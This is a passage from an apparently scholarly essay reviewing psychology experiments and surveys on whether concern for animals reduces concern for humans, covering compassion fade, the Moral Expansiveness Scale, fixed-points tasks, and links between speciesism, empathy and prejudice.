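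In the next experiment, 212 students imagined finding $10 and getting a letter about polar bears. Non-environmentalists offered $6.21 to help a single named bear and $4.64 to help the world's polar bears. Environmentalists offered about the same for both.

The panda experiment used real money. Experimenters paid 171 students $5 each, then gave them a letter about one, two or eight pandas, all with names, ages and photographs. The charity needed the same amount in every letter. The table shows the average gifts alongside those from the Swedish experiments.

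| Victims and donors | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, real money (crowns) | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Unrelated children, hypothetical (crowns) | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Children in one family, hypothetical (crowns) | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| Pandas, non-environmentalists, real money (dollars) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.25 |
| Pandas, environmentalists, real money (dollars) | 2.50 | 3.30 | 2.93 |

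Non-environmentalists gave steadily less as the number of pandas rose, while environmentalists' giving did not change significantly. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that people who already care about a cause have thought about its scale before, so an appeal reminds them of a commitment, while others rely on how the appeal makes them feel. If so, animal campaigners may be the least likely to run short of compassion when the victims are animals, although critics accuse them of using it up.

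One problem with this comparison is that the students said whether they were environmentalists only after deciding what to give. Giving little to eight pandas might have made a student less inclined to call herself an environmentalist, which could have put more of the small amounts in the non-environmentalist group. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend asking about environmentalism first. They also did not measure what anyone would give to people.

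### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Experiments have given little support to the identifiable victim effect. In *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. With two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The largest experiments found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants that found a correlation of 0.004.

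Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed those results and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings over null ones. After they corrected for it, the average correlation was 0.002. They also ran their own version of the experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* and found no support for the effect. Their estimate of the effect was zero to three decimal places, and the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval was 0.3 percent of the variation in donations.

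Experiments on whether people give less when there are more victims have had more mixed results. In the original experiments by the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people gave far more toward treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight, though the treatment cost the same. In a 2019 repeat of one of these experiments, 1,835 Americans were about equally willing to give to one child and to eight. The gifts were hypothetical and capped at $5, and many people offered the full amount, so the cap may have hidden a difference. Even with the cap, participants offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American, so group membership affected their offers more than the number of children did.

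*The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals focused on one victim and those focused on many, whether in emotion, helping or support for policies. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child generally strengthened people's emotions without making them willing to give more, so stronger emotions evidently don't always lead to more giving, even within a single session. One of the experiments did find compassion fade, however.

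In *Helping one or helping many*, Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019) meta-analyzed studies of compassion fade to reconcile the competing explanations for it. They also examined whether the effect depends on the kind of disaster, including its duration and the severity of the threat. This matters for animals because farming is a chronic problem, while an oil spill is a sudden one. Västfjäll and colleagues point out that sudden disasters with vivid news coverage can attract very large donations. Donors gave more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina, which had many victims.

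Even if total compassion never falls as the number of victims grows, compassion per victim does. The Americans who offered the same amount for one child as for eight offered an eighth as much per child in the group. In an earlier experiment, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 migrating birds as to save 200,000. These results show that people respond weakly to numbers, but not that they had used up a supply of compassion.

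### Three explanations

One explanation is attention. People can easily picture a single child, but their impression of a crowd is less detailed. In an experiment by the psychologists Stephan Dickert and Paul Slovic, people felt more sympathy for a child when they were looking at her than when they were remembering her. They felt less sympathy for her when other children were also in view. The family result fits this explanation, since people may picture a family as a single unit. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* found that people formed more coherent mental images of identified victims, that people with more coherent images felt more sympathy, and that people who felt more sympathy gave more.

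Another explanation is that a gift seems too small to matter when the problem is large. Five dollars seems to solve a larger share of the problem when there is one hungry child than when there are three million. People often judge by that share. Older research, which Ziano, Xiao and colleagues set out to replicate in *Numbing or sensitization*, found that people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The stork experiment fits this explanation well, because the platforms would help a smaller share of the larger population.

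The drop-in-the-bucket explanation works less well for small groups. When Västfjäll and colleagues asked students how likely a gift was to make a real difference, the average rating was 4.4 out of 5 for one child and 4.1 for two. The difference in how positive the students felt accounted for the difference in what they offered, but this small drop in ratings did not. The panda letters also asked for the same sum however many pandas they mentioned, and proposed to help all of them. The explanation also does not predict that arithmetic about moving objects would halve the gift to Rokia, since the arithmetic did not change how many others were hungry.

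The third explanation is that people suppress their feelings to avoid the burdens those feelings might bring. In *Escaping affect* (2011), C. Daryl Cameron and B. Keith Payne argue that people do this in advance when they expect to be asked to help a large group. For example, a man who sees a charity collector with a picture of a crowded refugee camp may look at his phone before he starts to feel anything. On this account, people could feel more for eight children than for one, but they prefer to avoid it.

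If this is right, sympathy should fade only when people expect helping to be costly, and only in people who are good at controlling their emotions. Cameron and Payne found both patterns. The second is hard to explain if eight children are more than people can feel for. People with better emotional control should then cope better with the group, but they were the ones who felt less sympathy for it.

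Västfjäll and colleagues argue that damping doesn't explain their results. If students had been avoiding painful feelings, negative feelings should have predicted how much the students gave, but positive feelings did instead. However, students who gave more may have felt better because they were giving, so this correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the expected cost. Damping could also still explain the result if people turn away from a crowd early enough to lose the pleasant feelings along with the painful ones.

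The explanations have different implications for concern about nonhumans. If attention is the limit, pictures of hens could distract donors from a child in the same leaflet, but not from a child they read about a week later. If donors think their help is too small to matter, learning about billions of farmed animals might make any gift seem pointless, unless they judge each problem separately. If people suppress their feelings, a campaign for hens would reduce sympathy for humans mainly by making people expect to be asked to give more. None of these explanations requires concern for hens and concern for children to draw on the same supply of compassion.

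### Fading is not transfer

Suppose a donor had a fixed stock of compassion, worth $20, that she divided among whoever needed help. One child would get $20, and eight children would get $2.50 each. The amount per child would fall, but the total would stay the same. A fixed stock therefore can't explain a falling total, the most striking form of compassion fade. The Swedish students hadn't run out of money either, since they had 70 crowns and kept most of them even when they saw eight children.

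Fading across more victims of one kind also says nothing about whether help moves from one kind to another. Consider two donors, Ann and Beth, who respond identically to any appeal for a single kind of victim. Only the appeal for both kinds tells them apart:

| Appeal | Ann gives to children | Ann gives to hens | Beth gives to children | Beth gives to hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | $20 | – | $20 | – |
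| Eight children | $12 | – | $12 | – |
| One hen | – | $5 | – | $5 |
| Eight hens | – | $3 | – | $3 |
| Eight children and eight hens | $12 | $3 | $9 | $3 |

Both women show compassion fade for children and for hens. Ann's gift to the hens comes from money she would otherwise have kept, while Beth's comes from the children. An experimenter who tested them only with the first four appeals would find no difference between them, however many times he repeated the experiment. The experiments with Rokia, Moussa and the pandas all used appeals for one kind of victim, so they can't show whether most people are like Ann or like Beth. (Donation records can say more about that.)

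The closest laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which people saw competing human needs side by side. People gave Rokia less when the statistics appeared beside her. Kogut and Ritov also found that when people could give to a single child, a group or both, they gave similar amounts to the child and the group. But fewer people gave anything, and the average gift was smaller, than when people saw only one of the two appeals. The comparison seems to have made people less generous overall, rather than just shifting money from one appeal to the other.

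That suggests another way in which concern for animals could harm people. A donor asked in a leaflet to weigh hungry children against caged hens might give less to both, rather than shift money from one to the other. Separate leaflets might not have this effect. This is only a guess, because the experiments compared humans with humans, and one of them belongs to a set of experiments whose main finding did not replicate.

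### Choosing to feel for a person or an animal

In later research, Cameron treats empathy as a choice that people make partly based on how hard they expect it to be. In his experiments, participants repeatedly choose whether to imagine what someone in a photograph is feeling or to describe the person objectively. They usually choose to describe, even when empathizing would cost them no money, and they tend to rate empathy as more effortful. This fits Waytz's argument that compassion takes mental work, but people who avoid that work may still be able to do it.

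Cameron, Lengieza and colleagues (2022), in *Empathic choices for animals versus humans*, used this method to compare empathy for humans with empathy for animals. In their first experiment, 193 people chose between empathizing with a human stranger and empathizing with a koala. They chose the human more often. They also found it more difficult to empathize with the koala, and those who found it more difficult were less likely to choose the koala.

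This setup forces a trade-off, because everyone who chose the koala had to turn down the human. It can show which one people prefer, but not whether feeling for a koala leaves them with less feeling for a person, since someone who prefers the koala may still be able to feel for both.

In two further experiments, Cameron and colleagues had participants decide whether to empathize with a human or stay objective, and separately whether to empathize with an animal or stay objective. Participants were more willing to empathize with the animal than with the human. Earlier, when participants had to choose between the two, they had preferred to empathize with the human.

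The reversal is difficult to explain by effort alone, because if koalas were simply harder to empathize with, people should have avoided them in both arrangements. Perhaps a direct choice makes people think about loyalty to their own species, or about which choice they could defend to someone else. Without the comparison, a koala may just be pleasant to think about, while a stranger's feelings could be complicated or create an obligation. Participants also often declined to empathize with the human when the choice didn't involve an animal, so concern for animals can't have been the reason.

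The result might have been different with another animal. Koalas are appealing and unfamiliar to most Americans, and people may be less eager to imagine the feelings of a broiler chicken, especially if they plan to eat it. The humans were strangers, so the experiments also provide little evidence about empathy for a brother or a friend. The researchers did not test whether people who had just empathized with an animal were less willing to empathize with a human afterward, which is the most important test of the claim that empathy is scarce.

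How a question is posed can affect other kinds of help too. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) therefore tested each of seven influences on helping with one project at a time, with two side by side, and with a forced choice between two. Public arguments about animals often resemble the forced choice. Commentators who set Cecil the Lion against human murder victims in effect asked readers to pick one. Someone who read about the lion and a murder on different days would be closer to the participants in Cameron's later experiments, who could feel for both.

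## Questionnaires that measure how far moral concern extends

Questionnaires about moral concern use the same two formats as Cameron's experiments with strangers and koalas. In one, people rate each being separately and can give all of them the top rating. In the other, they divide a fixed number of points, so giving a point to a dolphin leaves one fewer for the others. Psychologists have used both to find out whether people who care about distant beings care less about those close to them. The results differ between the two formats, even when the same people complete both.

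### Thirty beings in four zones

Early questionnaires recorded only whether a being was inside or outside a person's moral circle. People circled the beings that deserved moral concern, or crossed out those that didn't. If a woman circled both her daughter and a trout, her answers didn't show that she would save her daughter first. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, note that people asked which beings to exclude end up with larger circles than people asked which to include.

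Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, designed the Moral Expansiveness Scale to record degrees of concern for a wide range of beings. Moral expansiveness is how many kinds of being a person includes in the moral circle, and how strongly. Participants place each of 30 beings in one of four zones:

- Inner circle, 3 points: the being deserves the highest concern, and the participant feels obliged to ensure its welfare.
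- Outer circle, 2 points: it deserves moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- Fringes, 1 point: it deserves minimal concern, and the participant has no obligation to it.
- Outside the moral boundary, 0 points: concern for it would be extreme or nonsensical.

Totals can run from 0 to 90. Nothing limits the total, so a woman can put a bee in the inner circle without moving her husband out of it. In the first study, 117 American adults completed the scale online and scored 44.21 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.30. The beings form ten groups of three:

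| Group | Beings | Average score (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Parent, friend, partner or spouse | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, someone from the neighborhood, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered people | US president, US soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | Gay person, person with an intellectual disability, refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | Foreign citizen, member of the opposing political party, person with different religious beliefs | 4.52 |
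| High-sentience animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | Chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | Redwood tree, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

Most of this order matches the usual picture of moral concern as rings, with family at the center and plants near the edge. But participants gave the criminals, on average, less than half the score they gave two trees and a rose bush.

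People who gave high ratings to one group tended to give high ratings to others. Ratings of chimpanzees, dolphins and cows correlated at 0.32 with ratings of the ingroup, 0.36 with ratings of the outgroup and 0.48 with ratings of stigmatized people. With criminals excluded, no correlation between a human group and a nonhuman group was negative.

However, the scale is a poor measure of differences in concern for family, because almost everyone gave family and friends the highest rating. A father who would die for his son and a father who is merely fond of his would both choose the inner circle. If people who love animals were slightly less devoted to their families, these ratings would probably miss it. Crimston and colleagues also excluded anyone who rated villains above family or the ingroup, reasoning that they weren't taking the task seriously. That check is reasonable, but it could also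 remove a few people whose priorities really are unusual.

The zones combine judgments about what a being deserves and what the participant must do about it. The preprint *Deconstructing the Moral Circle* separates recognizing a being's rights from accepting obligations to it. A person may think that orangutans deserve strong protection without feeling responsible for providing it, and no zone fits that view. The difference matters for the claim that concern is scarce, because a person can recognize the rights of any number of beings without giving anything up, while each obligation they accept may take some of their time.

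### Kidneys, a dictator and a chimpanzee

Crimston and colleagues also tested whether people with high scores would give something up. In a study of 119 people, high scorers tended to put foreign needs ahead of national ones, such as medicines for poor people overseas ahead of the best hospitals at home (correlation 0.42). They also said they would be more willing to donate a kidney to people such as a refugee or a convicted murderer (0.25) and to give part of an inheritance to charities for animals and the environment (0.35).

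Another 289 people imagined a dictator who planned to wipe out a group unless one volunteer died in its place. For each of eight groups, participants said how many members would have to be at risk before they would volunteer, and they could answer "never." People who scored higher were more willing to die for people from their own hometown (a correlation of 0.17), people from Africa (0.24), prisoners (0.20) and coral reefs (0.23).

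High scorers were not less willing to die for their hometown, as they should have been if concern for distant beings took concern away from neighbors. But 18 of the 30 beings on the scale are human, so a high score may mostly reflect wide concern for people. The same participants also reported how connected they felt to nature on another questionnaire. Those who felt more connected were somewhat more willing to die for chimpanzees, reefs and redwoods, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.20. For the four human groups, the correlations were between −0.04 and −0.01, so feeling connected to nature and willingness to die for people look more independent than competing or mutually supportive.

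The sacrifices, such as dying or losing a kidney, were hypothetical, and it is easy to say one would make them. The scale's original instructions mentioned sacrifice, which could have inflated the link with a question about sacrificing oneself. Crimston and colleagues removed the word for later studies and still found correlations of 0.27 among 91 people and 0.23 among 87.

One study measured behavior as well as scores on the scale. After completing the scale, 89 Australian psychology students could join a letter-writing campaign to have a chimpanzee named Tommy recognized as a legal person, by writing a message of support for no extra course credit. The odds of joining were about 6 percent higher for each additional point on the scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from no increase to 11 percent. The 2018 review calls this volunteering, though students only had to write a short message.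 Because the beneficiary was a chimpanzee, the result doesn't show whether students with higher scores would give more or less time to helping people.

In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, two groups of real-world altruists, people with a record of helping, also scored higher on moral expansiveness than comparison groups did. Their wide moral concern may have led them to help or resulted from helping. Either way, their concern for animals evidently left them still willing to help.

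### A hundred moral units

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) used a fixed-points task, in which a person divides a set number of points of moral concern among groups. In Study 3a, 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units" among 16 rings, from immediate family to "all things in existence." Nine rings covered only humans, and the other seven included nonhumans such as mammals, amoebae, alien lifeforms and rocks. The instructions compared moral units to currency and described them as a person's capacity to help, give and show empathy.

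Each participant divided the units twice, once to show how people ideally should divide them and once to show how the participant did so in daily life. The more conservative participants were, the more units they gave to humans, with correlations of 0.26 for the ideal division and 0.32 for the everyday one. The most liberal participants divided their units about equally between humans and nonhumans.

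With only 100 units, anyone who gives more to nonhumans must give less to humans. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also think there is evidence that people distribute empathy in a zero-sum way. So in Study 3b, they let 263 Americans hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives again gave a larger proportion of their units to humans, but the correlation was only 0.14.

A person can give humans a smaller proportion of their moral concern without caring less about them. Suppose a conservative gives 90 units of concern to humans and 10 to nonhumans, while a liberal gives 90 to humans and 60 to nonhumans. Humans receive 90 percent of the conservative's total and 60 percent of the liberal's, although both gave humans the same amount.

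Waytz and colleagues found that political ideology was unrelated to the total concern a person gave to humans, to nonhumans or to everything together, and concluded that liberals and conservatives differ only in how they distribute concern. This is weak evidence that the two groups have equal concern for humans, because the totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. If one participant writes a number with 53 zeros and the others stay below a billion, the correlation depends almost entirely on that person's politics. All three correlations were 0.04, which is what a few enormous answers would produce. Waytz and colleagues got the same pattern without the most extreme participant, but the next largest totals may then have dominated. Ranking the totals would have avoided the problem.

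### What the heatmap shows

The best-known result of Study 3a is a pair of heatmaps of the 16 rings. The conservatives' map is brightest near the center and the liberals' toward the edge. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own friends and families.

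The maps come from a task in which participants clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle. They don't show how participants divided the 100 units, which was a separate task. A mother who cares most about her children and slightly about insects would click on the ring for all animals on earth, because her concern extends that far. A viewer who mistakes her click for what she cares about most will conclude that she cares more about insects than about her children.

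The blog essay *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* makes this correction and attributes the mistake to the maps' design. The caption made the mistake easier by describing the maps as showing "highest moral allocation," while the paper's text describes clicks marking the extent of the circle. The brightest color also stands for 20 on the liberals' map but 12 on the conservatives', so equally bright spots represent different numbers.

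The essay also argues that critics compare problems of different severity. A vegetarian may spend more time protesting about pigs than about her friends because only the pigs live in cages. If her friends were caged too, she would presumably protest about them first. People choose what to campaign about based on how bad they think a problem is as well as on whom they care about most, so a person's campaigns are a poor guide to her priorities.

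Correcting the heatmap doesn't change the result of the fixed-points task, in which liberals gave humans a smaller share of the 100 units than conservatives did. But that share combines nine human rings, so it doesn't show that liberals put animals above their families.

### The same people with and without a limit

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about liberals directly, using both arrangements, in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. They analyzed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, who completed a short version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, and four earlier online samples totaling 3,201 people, who completed a longer version. They then recruited 899 more people for a preregistered study (one whose plan is published in advance).

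Without a limit, concern for distant beings did not come with less concern for close ones, and in the first two datasets the two were positively correlated. People in the representative sample who rated human outgroups highly also tended to rate their relatives highly. *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, an earlier preprint of this work, reports a positive correlation in every sample. Liberals had larger circles because they gave higher ratings to marginalized people and the environment, and they rated family and friends about as highly as conservatives did.

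These political differences were small. Law told Dolan that ideology often accounted for 1 to 3 percent of the variation in concern for distant beings, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.10 to 0.17. The preference for family and friends was much larger. Unexpectedly, very conservative people in the representative sample showed no clear gap between relatives and outgroups, because they rated their relatives slightly lower than other participants did. That pattern did not reappear in the sample of 899, and Law considers it worth investigating but not yet established.

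The 899 participants then divided 100 points among seven categories: close others (family and friends), human outgroups, future generations, animals, plants, technology and criminals. This time there was a trade-off, with liberals giving more points than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly fewer to close others. People of every political view still gave the most points to close others.

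Two people can care equally about their families and still give them different numbers of points. Suppose Carla and David both rate family at 3 on the scale, but Carla rates animals at 3 and David rates them at 1. If each divides 100 points between family and animals in proportion to those ratings, Carla gives her family 50 points and David gives his 75. Carla then appears to care less about her family than David does, even though they gave family the same rating.

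Unlike the ratings, the points show who would lose if concern really were limited. Here the liberals' extra points for plants and future generations came at least partly from close others, rather than from the strangers and foreigners whom critics often describe as the victims of concern for animals. Because future generations are human, part of this shift was from people alive now to people not yet born.

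Other research that didn't limit how much concern participants could express is consistent with the ratings. *Impartial beneficence predicts greater and more uniform concern* reports three preregistered studies with 1,716 Americans. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should help others without favoring those close to them. Compared with other participants, those who endorsed it prescribed more care for people in distant relationships and no less for people in close ones. They also expressed more guilt about failing to provide care. The researchers asked about principles, blame and guilt, so participants could report any amount of each without giving anything up.

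### How a shared pool can produce a positive correlation

Some people may have more concern to give, just as some households have more money to spend on both holidays and restaurants. They would then rate both humans and nonhumans highly, even if all the concern they gave nonhumans would otherwise have gone to humans.

Suppose each person has a pool of concern and gives 20 percent of it to nonhumans. Someone with a pool of 60 units gives 48 to humans and 12 to nonhumans, while someone with 140 units gives 112 and 28. The second person gives more to both, so in a survey of the two, concern for nonhumans and concern for humans would rise together, even though each person could give humans more by giving nonhumans less.

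In general, let *T* be the size of a person's pool and *s* the share that goes to nonhumans. Concern for humans (*H*) and for nonhumans (*N*) are then:

*H* = (1 − *s*)*T*

*N* = *sT*

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together (positive) or whether one tends to be high when the other is low (negative). Write E for an average across people and *m* for the average share. If the size of the pool is unrelated to the share, the covariance is:

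Cov(*H*, *N*) = E[*s*(1 − *s*)] E(*T*²) − *m*(1 − *m*)[E(*T*)]²

The average of *s*(1 − *s*) equals *m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*s*), where Var is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. Substituting this gives:

Cov(*H*, *N*) = *m*(1 − *m*)Var(*T*) − Var(*s*)E(*T*²)

The covariance becomes more positive as people differ more in the size of their pools (the first term) and more negative as they differ more in how they divide those pools (the second term). A survey therefore finds a positive or negative correlation depending on which effect is larger, even though the trade-off within each person is the same.

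Suppose the average share for nonhumans is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average pool is 100 units. If the pools have a standard deviation of 40, the first term is 0.16 × 1,600 = 256 and the second is 0.01 × 11,600 = 116. The covariance is 140. Dividing by the standard deviations of *H* (33.8) and *N* (13.4) gives a correlation of about 0.31. The table shows what happens as the pools become more alike:

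| Standard deviation of pool size | First term | Second term | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 256 | 116 | 140 | +0.31 |
| 26 | 107 | 107 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 64 | 104 | −40 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −1 |

These spreads are plausible. In the first study with the Moral Expansiveness Scale, the standard deviation of the total scores was 28 percent of the average, which falls between the first two rows. The comparison is loose because people taking the scale assign ratings by zone rather than dividing up a pool of units, but they clearly differ in how much concern they report overall.

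The last row is the fixed-points task. Each person divides exactly 100 points, so someone who gives nonhumans ten more points than another person must give humans ten fewer. The correlation between the two is therefore −1, regardless of how people feel about either group. With more than two categories, some pairs can have positive correlations, but each category still has a correlation of −1 with the total for all the others. If seven categories vary equally, the average correlation between pairs is −1/6, or about −0.17, which is also the result if people divide their points at random.

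Unlimited ratings have the opposite problem. Some people have a larger pool of concern than others, some choose high numbers whatever the question, and some want to appear kind. Any of these differences would raise ratings of both cows and foreigners. A positive correlation could therefore come from any of them, or from concern for animals and concern for humans supporting each other.

So neither method can show whether someone who starts to care more about pigs will care less about people. That trade-off is built into the fixed-points task, and the unlimited ratings only compare different people with each other. Surveying the same people repeatedly would work better, though a person's total concern could also change between surveys.

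Unlimited ratings can still directly test the claim that people who care about animals are usually cold toward humans, because that claim describes a difference between people. It appears to be wrong in these American samples. The ratings don't rule out the possibility that the same people would be even warmer toward humans if they cared less about animals.

### Rings in other cultures and in childhood

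In the picture of rings, concern spreads outward in order, reaching foreigners before forests. Average ratings in the American sample fit this order, but averages elsewhere often don't. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison of students in 41 cultural groups. The groups agreed on most of the order, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom, but only 21 placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

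The other 20 groups contradict the idea that moral concern must extend to every category of people before it reaches nature. But their ratings don't show that concern for reefs reduced concern for foreigners. Students might rate political opponents low because of a bitter election, or foreigners low because of a hostile neighboring country.

Crimston and colleagues suggested that moral circles may shrink when basic needs go unmet, and that richer countries might therefore have wider ones. Kirkland et al. examined such social conditions across 36 countries in *Moral expansiveness around the world*. People had narrower circles where they perceived more economic inequality. But the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, was unrelated to the size of the circle. Generalized trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, partly explained the link with perceived inequality.

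Differences in trust could plausibly explain why some pools of moral concern are larger than others. Someone who expects strangers to be honest may find it easier to care about both foreigners and animals, without either concern causing the other. The findings don't rule out a limit on concern, but they suggest that any limit may depend less on measured inequality than on what people think of those around them. Comparisons between countries can't show that trust broadens anyone's moral concern, because trusting countries also differ from others in history, wealth and institutions.

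Marshall and colleagues report wider moral circles in younger children, taking in strangers, people far away and animals. This counts against what Crimston and colleagues supposed, that children start out more self-centered and gradually recognize the needs of others as their social world grows. It also means that concern for animals can't simply develop after a person has learned to care about everyone closer.

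There are at least two possible explanations for why children's moral concern narrows with age. Older children may take on stronger obligations to family and friends, leaving less concern for others, as we would expect if people had a fixed amount of concern. Or they may learn from adults which beings deserve concern. A child who eats beef at home and hears that the dog is part of the family could come to care less about cows without caring any more about her brother. Asking children of different ages whether a being deserves help can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that concern for cows falls with age.

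Young children's wide moral concern also does not show whether a wider or narrower circle is better. Marshall and colleagues note that philosophical arguments for wider concern have provoked a reaction from people who would rather cultivate an ordered love, sometimes called *ordo amoris*, that puts those nearby first. Someone who holds that view could accept that young children care widely and regard learning to put family first as part of growing up.

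## Surveys comparing attitudes to animals with attitudes to people

When people can rate both animals and humans as highly as they like, the two ratings may rise together partly because some people choose high numbers for everything. Other surveys reduce this problem by using separate questionnaires, for example one about circuses and animal experiments and another about racial equality or sympathy for people in trouble. These surveys still compare different people, but they can show whether those who care about animals are usually less concerned about humans, and which of them are.

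### Empathy for people

In 2000, Elizabeth Paul found that people who felt more empathy for animals also tended to feel more empathy for humans. The link was modest, so many people must have felt much more for one than for the other.

Taylor and Signal (2005) describe a survey of 137 children in which pet owners were no more empathetic than other children, and attachment to a pet was unrelated to empathy. A child can love a pet without thinking that other animals' interests count. When Taylor and Signal studied attitudes to animals in general, they did find a link with empathy.

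In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) measured speciesism, or giving a being less moral weight because of its species alone. For example, someone is speciesist if they think a pig suffers as much as a dog but count the pig's suffering for less because it is a pig. Participants rated six statements, such as that humans may use animals however they want, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). When 333 people answered the questionnaire again four weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, so the scale measures a fairly stable attitude.

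In a sample of 242 American adults recruited online, speciesism correlated at −0.46 with empathic concern, the tendency to feel protective toward people in trouble. In another sample of 140, the correlation was −0.26. People who gave animals more weight tended to report more sympathy for humans, though even the stronger correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in speciesism. Crimston and colleagues also found that people with wider moral circles reported more empathy and identified more with humanity as a whole.

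### Prejudice against groups of people

The 242 adults also completed questionnaires on racism, sexism and homophobia. People who scored higher on speciesism tended to score higher on all three. The last column of the table shows the correlations after Caviola and colleagues controlled for a preference for group hierarchy, their main explanation for the link.

| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | With preference for hierarchy removed |
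|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Conservatism | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content may have inflated some of the links between speciesism and prejudice. Agreement counts as speciesist on five of the six speciesism statements, and as racist on statements such as the one that Black people are demanding too much in their push for equal rights. Someone who agrees with most statements would therefore score high on both scales. This tendency can't explain the link with empathy, because someone who agrees with everything would score high on speciesism but not low on empathy.

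Scales of prejudice also can't detect every kind of coldness toward people. They measure hostility to particular groups, so someone who cares equally little about everyone could score low on racism and sexism. If some animal lovers were like this, the correlations with prejudice wouldn't show it. The correlation with empathic concern is better evidence on this point, because the statements used to measure empathic concern are about people in general.

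### A preference for hierarchy

Social dominance orientation is a general preference for some groups to rank above others. Psychologists measure it with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." The theory is that people apply this preference to both animals and humans. A foreman who thinks somebody always has to be at the bottom may see nothing wrong with how a farm treats its pigs or its migrant workers, while someone who dislikes ranking may object to both.

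Kristof Dhont, Gordon Hodson and a colleague set out this account in 2016 and tested it with surveys in Belgium, Britain and the United States. In each country, social dominance orientation largely accounted for the link between ethnic prejudice and speciesism. It did so better than right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to defer to established authorities and be hostile to people who defy them.

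Caviola and colleagues tested the account with partial correlations. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related among people who are alike on a third. Let *r*(S, R) be the correlation between speciesism and racism, and let D be social dominance orientation. The partial correlation is:

[*r*(S, R) − *r*(S, D) × *r*(R, D)] ÷ √[(1 − *r*(S, D)²)(1 − *r*(R, D)²)]

The numerator of the partial correlation is the correlation between speciesism and racism minus the correlation that social dominance orientation would produce if it were the only connection between them. Speciesism correlated at 0.32 with racism and 0.42 with social dominance orientation, and the partial correlation was 0.01. These figures imply that racism and social dominance orientation correlated at about 0.75. The numerator is then 0.32 − 0.42 × 0.75 = 0.005, and dividing it by the denominator, 0.60, gives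 0.01.

A correlation of 0.75 between the short questionnaires on social dominance orientation and racism means that they measure almost the same thing, which is unsurprising because a statement that some groups are inferior is close to a statement of racism. Controlling for social dominance orientation therefore removes most of what the racism scale measures. This would leave little for speciesism to correlate with, whatever the true cause of the link between speciesism and racism. The test is more informative for homophobia, which by the same calculation correlated with social dominance orientation at only about 0.3, but the link between homophobia and speciesism was weak to begin with.

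The test also can't show which attitude came first. Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson have proposed that believing in a wide gap between humans and animals makes it easier to demean people. Calling someone a rat strips him of moral worth only if people think rats have none. On this account, disregard for animals contributes to disregard for low-status people, whereas on the hierarchy account a preference for hierarchy produces both. If Costello and Hodson are right, persuading someone to respect pigs should also make him kinder to outgroups, but on the hierarchy account his view of people might not change. Experiments that emphasize the similarity of humans and animals can test these predictions.

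### Other things that could connect the two

Empathy is the most likely additional cause, since its link with speciesism was still −0.31 after the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation. Two people equally opposed to hierarchy may still differ in how much another creature's distress bothers them. A nurse who finds it hard to watch a patient in pain may find it equally hard to watch a calf in pain, whatever she thinks about hierarchy.

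Gender may also contribute to the link between speciesism and low empathy. Men averaged 3.82 on the speciesism scale and women 2.91, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. If men also report less empathy, a sample of men and women would show the link even if neither trait affected the other. The partial correlations did not adjust for gender.

Respondents' wish to look good could affect every questionnaire in the survey. Everett, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Speciesism, generalized prejudice, and perceptions of prejudiced others*, found that ordinary people expect a speciesist person to be prejudiced in other ways too. Someone anxious not to seem bigoted therefore has a reason to give kind answers about both chimpanzees and women. But this would matter much only if respondents saw speciesism as embarrassing, and many people openly defend zoos, leather and animal experiments.

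Politics could also connect attitudes to animals with attitudes to people, since liberals might support animal protection and minority rights as parts of the same platform. Testing this requires a survey that asks about politics, animals and people together.

### Rights for people and protection for animals

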